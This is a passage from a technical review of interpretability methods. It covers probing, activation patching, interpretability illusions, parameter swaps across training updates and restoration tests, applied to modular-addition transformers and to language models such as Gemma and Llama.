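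A lookup, like a clock, can work with only a few frequencies. For the AdamW networks, two to four frequencies in the sum were enough to reach 95% accuracy. Janati and colleagues also made a second lookup, whose stored scores compensate for the number of training pairs with each answer. After filtering, it got every pair right with the constant and any one of the 56 frequencies, on all five splits.

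They also excluded the training pairs, along with the pair being tested, from the average. Just before a sudden loss of accuracy in five networks, this restricted average gave the right answer for 98.18% to 100% of held-out pairs. The lookup control would have only zeros to average, so this version of the test rules it out. The test still groups the pairs by their answers and cannot distinguish between two networks that both generalise.

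### Readable without being used

We can often read a quantity from a state even when the network does not need that quantity there. Accuracy in the same five networks then fell sharply. At the failed checkpoints that Janati and colleagues examined, the networks got between 0.93% and 32.12% of held-out pairs right, but a fresh linear readout trained on the same final states got between 98.20% and 100% right. The answers were still linearly readable, so a probe of these states would not have revealed the failures. Swapping old and new parameters showed that the sudden failures came from the networks' own readouts.

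Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, removed what their probes had found. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The depth at any point is the number of open brackets. On harder versions of the task, with up to 40 kinds of bracket, a probe's estimate of the depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth.

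Deleting the probe's directions caused no loss of accuracy on these versions. The researchers also probed for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Deleting a few of this second probe's directions had almost no effect, but deleting the same number of random directions did substantial damage, so general robustness to small deletions doesn't explain the result.

The network depended on attention to the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. They found a similar contrast in a small transformer that had to match a verb to its subject, where blocking the one relevant connection reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs.

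However, the network may have used depth and distance earlier. When the researchers intervened on the vectors that set the attention weights, they found signs that the network used the probed directions to direct its attention. Deleting those directions after attention has retrieved the right bracket is too late to matter. A harmless deletion therefore shows only that the network no longer needs a quantity at that point, not that it never used it.

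### Visible waves in language models

Waves in a language model's hidden states can be just as misleading. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma 4 12B on addition and subtraction problems with answers up to 99. Late in the network, the hidden states arrange the answers on a circle by last digit, a wave of period 10.

They used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answer. The method takes pairs of prompts with different answers, such as 17 + 35 and 40 + 31, and swaps the components of their hidden states along a small set of directions. It then adjusts the directions until the swap makes the model write the other prompt's answer. With 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, the swap worked in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem came as text or as an image.

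They then ranked the learned directions by how closely each aligned with the Fourier waves, and swapped only some of the directions to measure how much of this effect came from the waves.

| Share of the full effect recovered | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 directions closest to the waves | about 84% | about 23% |
| The remaining directions alone | little | about 7% |

The wave-like directions produce most of the effect in Llama, but in Gemma neither half has much effect alone, and the full effect appears only when the model receives both. Adding the waves of a chosen number directly to the hidden state showed the same difference between the models. The chosen number became the top prediction in 52% of trials in Llama, but in Gemma the rate stayed near the chance level of about 5% at every layer and position tested.

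A picture of a clean circle would have suggested the same mechanism in both models. The Gemma swap by Juan and colleagues shows that a visible wave near the output can be a minor part of what controls the answer. They made the swap a few layers before the end, so the last layers could still respond to it, and the result does not show which directions the readout uses.

### Small components with large effects

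A component's size is also a poor guide to its importance. In the networks that Janati and colleagues trained with AdamW, the addition family accounted for 91% of the variation in the final states. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it accounted for 28%. Yet across both kinds of network, removing any one of the other families left average accuracy above 99.6%. Most of the variation in the Muon networks contributed little to getting the answer right.

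The opposite case, a component that looks negligible and matters a great deal, appears in Xu's measurements on ten language models. He compared two ways of measuring what an edit to the final hidden state does. The logit distance D is the total squared change in the logits, after subtracting any shift they all share. The second measure, F, approximates how far the predicted probabilities move. If δ is the change in a token's logit, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens, then both are sums over pairs of tokens:

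D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²

F = ½ Σ pₜ pₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

D counts every pair equally, and almost all pairs consist of tokens the model would never produce. F gives weight only to pairs in which both tokens are plausible. Xu's example is a sentence about pouring milk, which could end in "cup" or "glass". Suppose the model gives each a probability of one half. Raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives D = 2 and F = 0.5, and changes the odds from 1:1 to more than 7:1. The same change to two implausible words also gives D = 2, but F is close to zero and the prediction hardly changes.

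For a single singular direction of the readout, D and F both grow with the square of the singular value, so the singular value cancels in the ratio F/D. The ratio depends only on how much the plausible tokens differ along that direction. Xu found that in most of his twenty bands the ratio was within about a factor of two of the ratio for random directions. It rose steeply over the last few bands, where the singular values are smallest.

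Xu traced this to the choice between the two most probable tokens. A random band with 5% of the directions would hold, on average, 5% of the squared difference between the two tokens' readout vectors, but the band with the smallest singular values held several times as much. He also replaced this band in one text's final state with the same band from another text whose top prediction was the first text's runner-up. In almost every model, this shifted the odds towards the runner-up more than random replacements of the same length did.

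The effect varies widely between inputs. Changes in the smallest band altered the prediction more than random changes of equal length in only 47% to 68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Discarding the least amplified directions as noise would still be a mistake. When Xu removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the readout's directions, starting with the smallest singular values, the loss rose more than after random removal in every model.

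### Patches that open an unused path

A model with three hidden neurons illustrates another problem with patching a few directions. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and its output should equal x. The hidden state is (x, x, 0), and the readout multiplies the neurons by 1, 0 and 2 and adds the results.

Neuron 1 holds x, and the readout uses it. Neuron 2 also holds x, but the readout does not use it. Neuron 3 is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input, but the readout would respond strongly to a nonzero value. The table shows what happens when we run the model on x = 1 and patch in components from a run on x = −1.

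| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Neurons 2 and 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The last patch flips the output without changing neuron 1. The two hidden states differ along (0, 1, 1) because neuron 2 differs, and replacing that component changes neurons 2 and 3 by equal amounts. This sets neuron 3 to −1, a value it never has on a normal input, and the readout doubles that value. A researcher who sees only the output would conclude that the model stores x along (0, 1, 1).

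Patching neurons 2 and 3 together has no effect, although the direction lies entirely within the space they span. More generally, if patching a small set of directions changes the answer but patching a larger set that contains it does not, the small patch has probably activated a path that the network doesn't normally use.

Researchers described this effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. They found an apparent case in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right name. Patching one direction in a middle MLP moved the model towards the wrong name, but patching the whole MLP did not. They found an effective direction even in an MLP with random weights. Distributed alignment search can also find such directions, because it looks for any that change the output.

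Defenders of the method replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad and would also rule out explanations that everyone accepts. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and tested.

In the same model, the readout responds only to the direction (1, 0, 2), so this is the most natural direction to patch. Patching it gives the hidden state (0.6, 1, −0.8) and the intended output of −1, but this patch also activates neuron 3. When a network spreads a variable over many neurons, almost any patch creates combinations of values that normal inputs do not produce, so an unusual state is not enough to call the patch an illusion.

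Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about what this shows about the normal computation. One part of the warning seems right to me, and the reply doesn't refute it. A successful patch shows how the readout responds to a change, but locating a feature also requires a separate measurement on unedited inputs to show that the network normally uses that route.

### Positions other than the last

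For the input "a b =", a transformer also has final vectors at a and b. No attention step follows the last layer, so replacing these two vectors with anything leaves the answer unchanged.

Before the attention step of a one-layer network, the vectors at a and b hold all the network's information about the two numbers, and patching either one can change the answer. If a researcher patches each position at each layer, the effect always ends up at the last position. This happens in every transformer, so it isn't evidence about a particular one, but the layer at which the effect moves there is.

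Longer answers complicate this because a model may write 52 as two tokens, in which case the final state before the 5 determines only the 5. Juan and colleagues split their 22 directions in Gemma into nine that align with the readout's weights for the ten digits and 13 that those weights do not respond to. The nine made up only about a tenth of the learned subspace by squared length, but without them the swap succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

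The other 13 directions affected the next digit. The researchers gave the model the nine components from one answer, such as 52, and the 13 from another answer with the same first digit, such as 57. The probability of the correct first digit stayed at about 0.965. At the next step, the model's top prediction was the second digit of the answer that supplied the 13 components (7 in this example) in 77.6% of cases.

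This worked because the edit came at layer 43, so later layers computed new attention keys and values from the edited vector, and attention at the next position used them. The same change after the last layer would affect neither digit, except possibly through normalisation, because the digit readout does not respond to these directions and no later attention step uses the vector. To test a two-digit answer at the final hidden state, a researcher has to edit the state before each digit separately, and even those edits will not capture how the first position affects the second.

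## What happens when several parts of one network are tested?

No published study appears to have removed the same feature from both the embedding table and the final hidden state of one network and compared the results. Doing so would show whether the trained layers and the readout need matching patterns.

Several studies come close, by working at one of the two sites or by testing several sites with different methods:

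| Study | Embedding table | Layers in between | Final hidden state or readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sager and colleagues | Removed or kept frequencies | | |
| Nanda and colleagues | Measured the spectrum | Removed or kept ten directions | Removed the direct path around the MLP |
| Zhou and colleagues | Transplanted the whole table | Removed frequencies from attention and MLP outputs | |
| Jia | Transplanted the whole table | Transplanted attention and MLP | Transplanted the readout |
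| Janati and colleagues | Restored older embeddings | Rearranged the addition family | Removed pattern families, replaced the readout |

Janati and colleagues removed the token waves from final hidden states with almost no loss of accuracy, but they did not complete the comparison by removing those waves from the same networks' embedding tables.

### Swapping parameters across one update

Janati and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 113. The networks generalise and later suddenly lose accuracy. For each of five networks without normalisation, they saved the parameters just before and just after an update that left both training and test accuracy below 90%. They then combined the old readout with the new final states, and the new readout with the old final states, without retraining.

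| Test accuracy (%) | U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 | U5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old states, old readout | 95.49 | 94.14 | 99.99 | 89.54 | 91.34 |
| New states, old readout | 96.39 | 94.18 | 100.00 | 91.01 | 98.66 |
| Old states, new readout | 31.86 | 13.56 | 1.01 | 50.80 | 66.75 |
| New states, new readout | 31.87 | 9.09 | 0.93 | 53.60 | 66.33 |
| Failed states, freshly trained readout | 98.72 | 98.20 | 100.00 | 98.77 | 100.00 |

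The old readout did slightly better on the new states than on the old ones, so the update to the readout caused the collapse in all five networks. The answers were still linearly readable in the failed states (last row). For U4 and U5, the failed states come from one and four updates later. Fresh readouts scored at most 0.23% on the states of untrained networks, so they do not succeed on arbitrary states.

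A single small update could do so much damage because the average final state had become enormous, with a length of more than 10,000. If ΔW is the change in the readout, h the new final state and μ the average state over the training pairs, the change in the logits is

ΔW h = ΔW (h − μ) + ΔW μ

The second term is the same for every input. When Janati and colleagues added only this term to the scores from the old readout, accuracy came within 0.33 percentage points of the failed network's in each case. When they added only the first term, accuracy stayed at 87.20% or more. So a constant offset in favour of some answers was enough to ruin the predictions, even though the states still distinguished the sums.

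The problem began well before the damaging update. Rounding errors in the usual calculation of the loss can distort the gradients once the loss is close to zero. Correcting the gradients for the damaging update alone prevented none of the five failures, but correcting the calculation from step 6,000 onwards prevented all five up to step 100,000. By step 15,000, the average states in the uncorrected networks were already 2.2 to 3.8 times as long as in the corrected ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of this growth from that of the optimiser's accumulated history.

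In another run, they froze one group of parameters at step 44,000 and trained the rest for 2,000 more updates. Freezing either the readout or the attention and MLP weights prevented a failure during that period. Freezing the token embeddings only delayed it, from step 44,710 to step 44,910. Even if an update to one part triggers a failure, other parts may have had to change first.

### Failures caused by the embeddings

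Janati and colleagues also trained four networks with normalisation before the attention step, the MLP and the readout, using the corrected loss from the start. All four generalised, then failed between steps 14,271 and 15,789. This time the researchers tested all eight combinations of old and new embeddings, hidden layers and readout.

| Test accuracy (%) | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
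| Before the update | 99.70 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.87 |
| After the update | 1.63 | 54.55 | 62.86 | 1.03 |
| Only the embeddings updated | 1.61 | 53.73 | 57.93 | 1.05 |
| Everything except the embeddings updated | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.41 |
| Fresh readout, states before the update | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.15 |
| Fresh readout, states after the update | 17.35 | 64.86 | 93.82 | 2.65 |

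Restoring the old embeddings brought accuracy back to between 98.41% and 100%, so the embedding update caused the damage in all four networks. The embeddings include both the position vectors and the token table, and the swap does not show which of them mattered.

After the failures, a fresh linear readout of the final state could still recover 93.82% of the answers in N3, but only 2.65% in N4. A swap can therefore lead to the same diagnosis whether a linear readout can recover almost all of the answers or hardly any. A nonlinear readout might have recovered more in N4.

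#### Why one diagnosis fits different hidden states

Toy network A, which adds modulo 5 with waves of frequency 1, can fail in both ways. Suppose an update turns the circle of its embedding table by 36°, so that the row for n becomes

(cos(72°n + 36°), sin(72°n + 36°))

Adding the angles of a and b turns the final state by 72°, one step around the circle. The unchanged readout now gives an answer one too high for every pair, so accuracy is 0%. Frequency 1 is still at full strength in both the embedding table and the final state, and a new readout could get every pair right.

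Suppose the update sets the table to zero instead. All final states become zero, accuracy falls to 20%, and no readout can do better. In both cases, putting back the old table restores 100% accuracy. A swap can therefore identify the update that caused the damage, but it does not show where the network stores the feature or whether the feature survived.

A swap can also make undamaged parts look damaged. If an update turns the table by 36° and the readout by 72° to match, network A still gets every answer right, but pairing either new part with the old version of the other gives 0% accuracy. Trained networks drift in a similar way. In U1, the readout from step 17,200 had 99.12% test accuracy with its own states, but 14.05% with the failed states from step 17,494. The readout from step 17,493 scored 96.39% on those failed states. The comparison has to span a single update, because drift accumulated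 over several updates may look like damage.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network at the final hidden state. They call everything before it the encoder and the last linear map the readout. They train a linear probe on the final states, with the same split between training and test examples as the network. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, they conclude that the readout is poorly calibrated to the states.

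They applied this and other measures to modular addition, to combining permutations, and to determining whether the number of negative values among chosen inputs is even or odd. In their account of grokking, the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the encoder improves slowly and continuously. The final states therefore become more useful while accuracy on new examples is still low.

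This diagnosis fits the five networks without normalisation well, but N3 shows its limits. A fresh readout was 31 percentage points more accurate than N3's own, which suggests that the network's readout was miscalibrated. But replacing the old readout with the new one never changed test accuracy by more than 0.06 points, whatever the other parts were. The readout no longer suited the states because the embedding update had moved them.

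Chou and colleagues' measure compares the current readout with the best readout their procedure can train on the current states, whereas a swap compares parameters before and after an update. A split at the final state also cannot separate the embedding table from the layers, because both are in the encoder.

### The same edit at successive depths

Janati and colleagues came closer to tracking one kind of feature through a network by editing a four-layer transformer that had 99.30% accuracy. At several places in the transformer, they moved the addition family's energy to other frequencies, scrambled the family's phases, or set the whole output to zero.

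| Accuracy after the edit (%) | Frequencies moved | Phases scrambled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 1 | 99.30 | 99.30 | 86.31 |
| Attention output, layer 2 | 99.33 | 99.29 | 0.94 |
| Attention output, layer 3 | 99.29 | 99.30 | 0.44 |
| MLP activations, layer 3 | 1.66 | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| MLP output, layer 3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| Attention output, layer 4 | 3.58 | 0.00 | 58.44 |

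The network needs the attention outputs in layers 2 and 3, but they don't have to carry any particular pattern in the sum. They presumably supply something else, such as patterns in a or b alone. The arrangement of the addition family first matters at the MLP activations in layer 3, which fits the view that neurons create the products of token waves.

In layer 4, scrambling the attention output did far more harm than deleting it. Scrambled output can push the prediction towards a wrong answer, while later layers may compensate for missing output. A collapse after scrambling therefore does not show that the network needed the original output at that layer.

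The values for moving and scrambling come from one random draw of five, and the results in later layers varied between draws. The finding about where the family first matters is more reliable. In results averaged over the five draws, the first place where scrambling phases removed more than half the accuracy was an MLP's activations at ten of eleven checkpoints of accurate two- and four-layer networks, and an MLP's output at the other. The embedding table is not in this series because each of its rows depends on one number, so no row can contain a pattern in the sum.

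#### Filters on attention and MLP outputs

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared attention and MLPs in a GPT-2-XL model fine-tuned on addition. They classed waves as low-frequency if they had fewer than 50 cycles over the range of possible answers. Removing the low frequencies from all attention outputs did not reduce accuracy, and neither did removing the high frequencies from all MLP outputs. Removing either band from both kinds of module greatly reduced accuracy.

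The researchers concluded that the MLPs mainly use low frequencies to estimate the size of the answer, while attention uses high frequencies to find remainders, such as whether the answer is even. If the estimate is near 108, for example, the answer's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 distinguish it from nearby numbers. The model's intermediate predictions fit this account, since between layers 20 and 30 they were often within 10 of the right answer but seldom exact.

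These filters affect the final hidden state indirectly, because that state is the sum of the last token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention and MLP modules at its position. If every output loses a band, the final state keeps only the starting vector's part of that band. But the filter also removes earlier modules' contributions to the band from the input of every later module, so the loss of accuracy could come from the readout or from any layer before it.

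The parts may not have the same roles in every network. In 2026, Juan and colleagues found that the waves accounted for most of the effect of their swaps in Llama 3.1 8B but much less of it in Gemma 4 12B.

### From the input position to the answer position

Some researchers edit different positions to trace how information reaches the answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three language models 144 problems of the form "what month is four months after March?" When choosing among the twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

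The input-directed edit changes the hidden state at the word for the starting month. To turn March into April, the researchers added the average state for April at that layer minus the average state for March. The output-directed edit changes the state at the last position. For this edit, they grouped the problems by the month the model predicted and added the average state for the new answer minus the average for the old one. They measured how far each edit raised the new answer's logit relative to the old one's.

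Input-directed edits had a larger effect than output-directed edits in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in the last third. Editing the word for the number of months, rather than the one for the starting month, also worked in the early layers. The researchers found the same two phases in similar problems about weekdays and clock times.

Part of this pattern follows from how the edits work. Right after the lookup, the average state for a month is its row in the embedding table, so the input-directed edit replaces March with April exactly as rewriting the question would. The last word's state at that stage is the same for every problem, so the output-directed vector is zero and has no effect. After the last attention step, only the last position still affects the answer, so the output-directed edit can change the answer but the input-directed edit can't.

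The comparison is informative because it shows where one edit overtakes the other and how sharply. Haim and McNamee found a sharp change in all three models. They made their output-directed vectors by averaging over problems with the same predicted answer, so these vectors, like retention of the addition family, depend on grouping problems by answer. The edits show that late layers respond to the difference between two such averages, but not which features make up that difference.

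#### Patching a network that predicts from data

*Prior-data fitted networks* take a set of known data points as input and predict the values at new points. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes patches between two sine waves, A and B, at six successive blocks of such a network. Each patch replaced the states at the new points in the run on A with those from the run on B. If ŷ stands for a set of predictions and MSE for the mean squared error between two sets, the effect of the patch is

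1 − MSE(ŷ_patched, ŷ_B) / MSE(ŷ_A, ŷ_B)

The effect of a patch is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 1 if it becomes the prediction for B. Across 50 pairs of waves, patching the state that enters the second block, or any later one, gave an effect of 0.999. The output followed B almost completely even though the remaining blocks still received the data for A through attention.

Patching the state that enters the first block had no effect. At that point the state contains only the times at which the network has to make predictions, which were the same for both waves. The data reach these states only through the first block's attention. A patch can therefore have no effect even when the network needs the information, because the information has not yet reached the patched state.

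The same work compares two depths of TabPFN, a larger network of this type with 24 blocks, on eight pairs of real datasets. The researchers patched the 64 of 192 directions along which the states varied most. After block 12, this transferred 59% to 95% of the effect of patching the whole state, compared with 6% to 35% for random directions. After block 24, the ranges were 77% to 96% and 23% to 39%. A third of the directions therefore accounted for most of the effect at both depths. But the researchers chose the directions separately at each block, so the results do not show that the network keeps the same features in the same directions.

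### Shaping the final state during training

A researcher can also intervene on the final hidden state while the network is still learning. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 97 with an extra term in the loss. The term uses a version of the final state that a learned linear map has reduced from 128 entries to 64 and that is then scaled to unit length:

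z = Ph / ‖Ph‖

The extra loss is low when the vectors z for training pairs in the same group are close together and those for pairs in different groups are far apart. Pairs are grouped by their sum modulo 97 in one condition, by their difference in another, and at random in a third, where the groups have the same sizes as the sum groups.

The companion paper *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) adds grouping by magnitude. Two pairs (a, b) go in the same group if their a values fall in the same band of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) and their b values do too. A run counted as successful if it reached stable 95% accuracy on new pairs within 50,000 epochs.

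| Grouping in the extra loss | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| By the sum | 22 of 30 |
| By the difference | 14 of 15 |
| By magnitude | 1 of 15 |
| At random | 0 of 20 |

All ten runs without the extra loss also succeeded, so none of these groupings made success more likely than ordinary training did. Grouping by the sum could make training succeed sooner. One run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 from the same starting weights without the extra loss. The failures under this grouping probably came from a side effect of the extra loss, which made the weights two to three times as large. When Howe limited the overall size of the weights, all ten runs at the strongest setting succeeded. Large weights alone do not explain the failures under random grouping, since grouping by the difference enlarged the weights just as much.

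#### Why grouping by the difference does not prevent addition

The sum and the difference need the same token waves. With w = 2πk/p, the identity for the difference is

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity for the sum has the same two products with a minus sign between them, so an embedding table with cos(wa) and sin(wa) works for both the sum and the difference. Howe argues that the difference grouping therefore pushes the network towards the right token features, even though the difference combines them in the wrong way.

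The hidden features still have to differ. Modulo 5, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 1) have the same difference, 4, but their sums are 2 and 1. If the final state depended only on the difference, the readout would give both pairs the same answer. A network that learns addition under this extra loss must therefore also keep patterns that depend on the sum.

A final state with 128 entries has room for both, since each frequency needs only two directions for the sum and two for the difference. The network may produce the difference waves anyway, as a by-product of the sum waves. The extra loss can use the directions that contain the difference while the readout does not.

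Howe's explanation for the failure of magnitude groups, that periodic features cannot express them, is too strong as a general claim. On a circle of frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 9 occupy a single arc of about 33°, so a table with that frequency could separate the bands. At higher frequencies, neighbouring numbers may lie far apart on the circle, which makes the grouping harder to combine with the waves that a network happens to learn. Several of the unsuccessful runs also reached substantial accuracy on new pairs by the end, so this grouping may only delay generalisation.

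#### What training cannot reveal about the finished network

The extra loss acts on the final state, but its gradients also change every earlier part of the network. With grouping by the sum at the strongest setting, the embedding table's energy became concentrated in a few frequencies earlier than in any other condition Howe tracked. The benefit may therefore have come from the table, the layers, the final state or all of them together.

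The extra loss can also help when it is applied only early in training. When Howe used it to group pairs by the sum for the first 2,000 epochs and then trained normally, all ten runs succeeded, with a typical speed-up of 2.7-fold, compared with 1.25-fold when the loss stayed on throughout.

For the same reason, 14 successes out of 15 with grouping by the difference do not show that the finished networks use the difference. Their final states may contain it only because the extra loss rewarded it. Removing the patterns in the difference from those states while keeping the trained readout unchanged would show whether the answers depend on those patterns.

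## Which experiments would locate a feature?

Take a network that adds modulo p and has separate weights for its embedding table and its readout. A researcher suspects that the table supplies token waves of frequency k, that the layers combine them into a wave of the same frequency in the sum, and that the readout uses this sum wave to pick the answer. Five experiments would test this:

1. Remove the token waves from the table. If accuracy collapses, the layers need them.
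2. Remove the sum wave from the final hidden state. If accuracy collapses, the readout needs it.
3. Remove the token waves from the table again, but put the original sum wave back into the final hidden state. If accuracy recovers, the sum wave is enough for the right answer even when the rest of the state is damaged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after each attention step and each MLP, to find where the sum wave becomes usable.
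5. Replace the sum wave with the one from another input, and check that the answer changes to the one the hypothesis predicts.

Each experiment needs held-out pairs and matched controls.

### Removing the pattern at both sites

Steps 1 and 2 together have four possible outcomes.

| Removal causes a collapse at | Claim this permits | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | The layers need the token waves, and the readout can do without this sum wave | The final state has a backup, such as another frequency, or the edit missed part of the sum wave |
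| Final state only | The readout needs the sum wave, and the layers can do without these token waves | The filter used the wrong order of tokens, or the layers can build the sum wave from other frequencies |
| Both | The layers need the token waves, and the readout needs the sum wave | The sum wave may come from other patterns in the table, while the token waves serve another purpose |
| Neither | The network can do without either pattern | Both have backups, or the edits were too small or in the wrong directions |

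The same interventions on one network can give different results at different frequencies. The final state of toy network A, which adds modulo 5, is (cos θ, sin θ) with θ = 2π(a + b)/5. We can add a layer that computes (cos²θ − sin²θ, 2 sin θ cos θ), which equals (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), and a readout that scores candidate c by cos(2θ − 4πc/5). The new network also gets every pair right. Tests at frequency 1 will find that only the table matters, while tests at frequency 2 will find that only the final state matters. Both results are correct, but neither shows that the added layer computes the frequency-2 wave from the frequency-1 wave.

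### When a removal does nothing

Suppose eleven neurons each hold the same value x, which is 1 or −1, and the output is the sign of their total. A researcher can set any ten of them to zero without changing the output. Replacing the neurons' values one at a time with those from an input with the opposite x doesn't change the output until the sixth replacement, when the total becomes 5x − 6x = −x. Testing any single neuron in either way would therefore show no effect on the output, although only these neurons hold x.

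This code is redundant, because one neuron is enough. If the network gave an answer only when the total was above 5 or below −5, the code would be distributed, because at least six neurons would have to contribute. Removing any five would still not change the answer.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer language model. Each prompt contained five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new case. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the vector at the last token of the examples. But replacing that vector with its average from another task's prompts never made the model switch tasks, whichever layer they edited. Setting the vector to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce the model's accuracy either.

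Replacing the layer 8 vectors at all the example tokens made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials for the best pair of tasks. Replacing them at only ten positions did not reliably cause a switch, and replacing them at one to three had no effect. So the model did not need the information at any one position, although the examples together determined the task.

The 96% is far from typical. The average over all 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang attribute this to differences in answer format. Some of the failures at single positions were also inevitable, because changing an earlier token's vector after the last attention step can't affect the answer.

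A researcher can check an adding network for redundancy by removing several frequencies together. For example, toy network B, the lookup network for addition modulo 5, still works if either sum frequency is removed from its final state, but fails if both are. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found have only 31 non-empty combinations, few enough to test them all.

### Damaging the table and restoring a later part

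For restoration, the researcher runs the same input through the intact network and the one with the edited table. If h_clean and h_damaged are the two final hidden states, and Q projects onto the directions to restore, the repaired state is

h′ = h_damaged + Q(h_clean − h_damaged)

The recovered share measures how much of the damage this repairs:

recovered share = (restored − damaged) / (clean − damaged)

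Suppose accuracy is 100% in the intact network, 20% after the table edit and 84% after restoration. The recovered share is (84 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.8. A share of 0 means restoration did not help, and 1 means it repaired all the damage. The share is negative if restoration lowers accuracy further, and it exceeds 1 if the restored network does better than the intact one.

Accuracy can greatly overstate how much a repair restores. Removing frequency 1 from network A's table makes its final state zero. Restoring just 1% of the sum wave produces logits that are tiny but in the right order, so accuracy returns to 100% and the recovered share is 1. However, the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest rises only from 0 to 0.007, compared with 0.691 in the intact network. A researcher should therefore calculate the share from the logits as well as from accuracy.

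Restoring the whole final state gives a recovered share of exactly 1, because the readout then receives the same vector as in the intact run. This would happen in any network, even one that had memorised random labels.

The test is informative only when the researcher restores a small part of the state, and even then a random part can help. Restoring k of a state's d directions, chosen at random, moves the logits on average k/d of the way back to their intact values, or a sixteenth of the way for 8 of 128 directions. Network A's example shows that much smaller changes can restore the right answer when nothing else in the state pushes the logits toward a wrong one. The recovered share must therefore be well above what random subspaces of the same dimension recover.

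#### Restoration in the two toy networks

Removing frequency 1 from the table also makes network B's final state zero. If we put back only the wave of frequency 1 in the sum, candidate c scores 0.2 cos(2π(a + b − c)/5). The right answer gets 0.2, candidates off by 1 get 0.06, and those off by 2 get −0.16. Accuracy returns to 100%, as it does in network A, so the recovered share is 1 for both.

This sum wave is enough to produce the right answer in both networks, but removing it from an intact final state harms only network A. A researcher has to test both restoration and removal to find this difference, because restoration alone cannot reveal it.

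### Choosing the subspace

To keep luck out of the score, a researcher should choose the directions on training inputs and measure their effect on held-out ones.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, followed this procedure for removal in 20 small transformers that add modulo 113. Each transformer learned addition in two artificial languages, with different symbols for the same numbers. They averaged the final hidden states of the training pairs by answer and found the eight directions along which these averages varied most. They then replaced the components of the held-out states along those directions with a mean, and accuracy fell by 99.2 percentage points. It fell by only 0.1 points when they used random subspaces of the same size, or eight directions from a separately trained network.

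The directions were chosen by grouping the training states by answer, but the edit changes each held-out state on its own. It therefore cannot copy answers between inputs, whereas keeping only the addition family does.

The result is also more informative than a collapse after removing the whole addition family, because that would happen in any accurate network. In a version of network B with one unit for each of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, the averages vary equally along 112 directions, and removing eight of them would leave most answers right. The trained networks depend on far fewer directions. The result does not rule out every kind of lookup, because one limited to 128 entries might behave differently from this enlarged network B.

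In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used partial restoration with controls on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid or a ring. They compared a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended on the same word, rather than an intact run with a damaged one. They measured how strongly the model favoured that word's neighbours on the grid over its neighbours on the ring.

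Copying the whole state at the last position from the grid run transferred almost the full preference in late layers, as expected so close to the output. Adding a single direction, the average state for grid contexts minus the average for ring contexts, gave a recovered share of 0.449 on held-out contexts. Random vectors of the same length and a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction itself matters, but the intervention required adding five times the average difference, which may produce states unlike any the model normally has.

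### Repeating the tests at intermediate layers

In a one-layer transformer that adds, attention brings the token waves to the "=" position, where the MLP processes them. If the MLP creates the sum wave, restoring the sum directions after the MLP should repair the effect of a damaged embedding table, but restoring them just before the MLP should not. If attention has already multiplied some of the waves together, restoring the sum directions before the MLP should also help.

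Choosing directions is harder before the MLP. Riemenschneider and Frank chose eight directions there by the same method. Removing them lowered accuracy by 95.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.1 points. This drop may not mean that the sum feature already exists at that point.

However, the chosen directions may contain token waves such as cos(wa). Averaging cos(wa) over all 113 pairs with the same sum gives zero, but a training set with 30% of the pairs contains only about 34 pairs for each sum, and their average typically leaves about a tenth of the wave. If the state has no stronger pattern in the sum, these remainders determine which directions the method selects, and removing those directions then removes the full token waves. A regression that fits token waves and sum waves to the training states together would separate them better.

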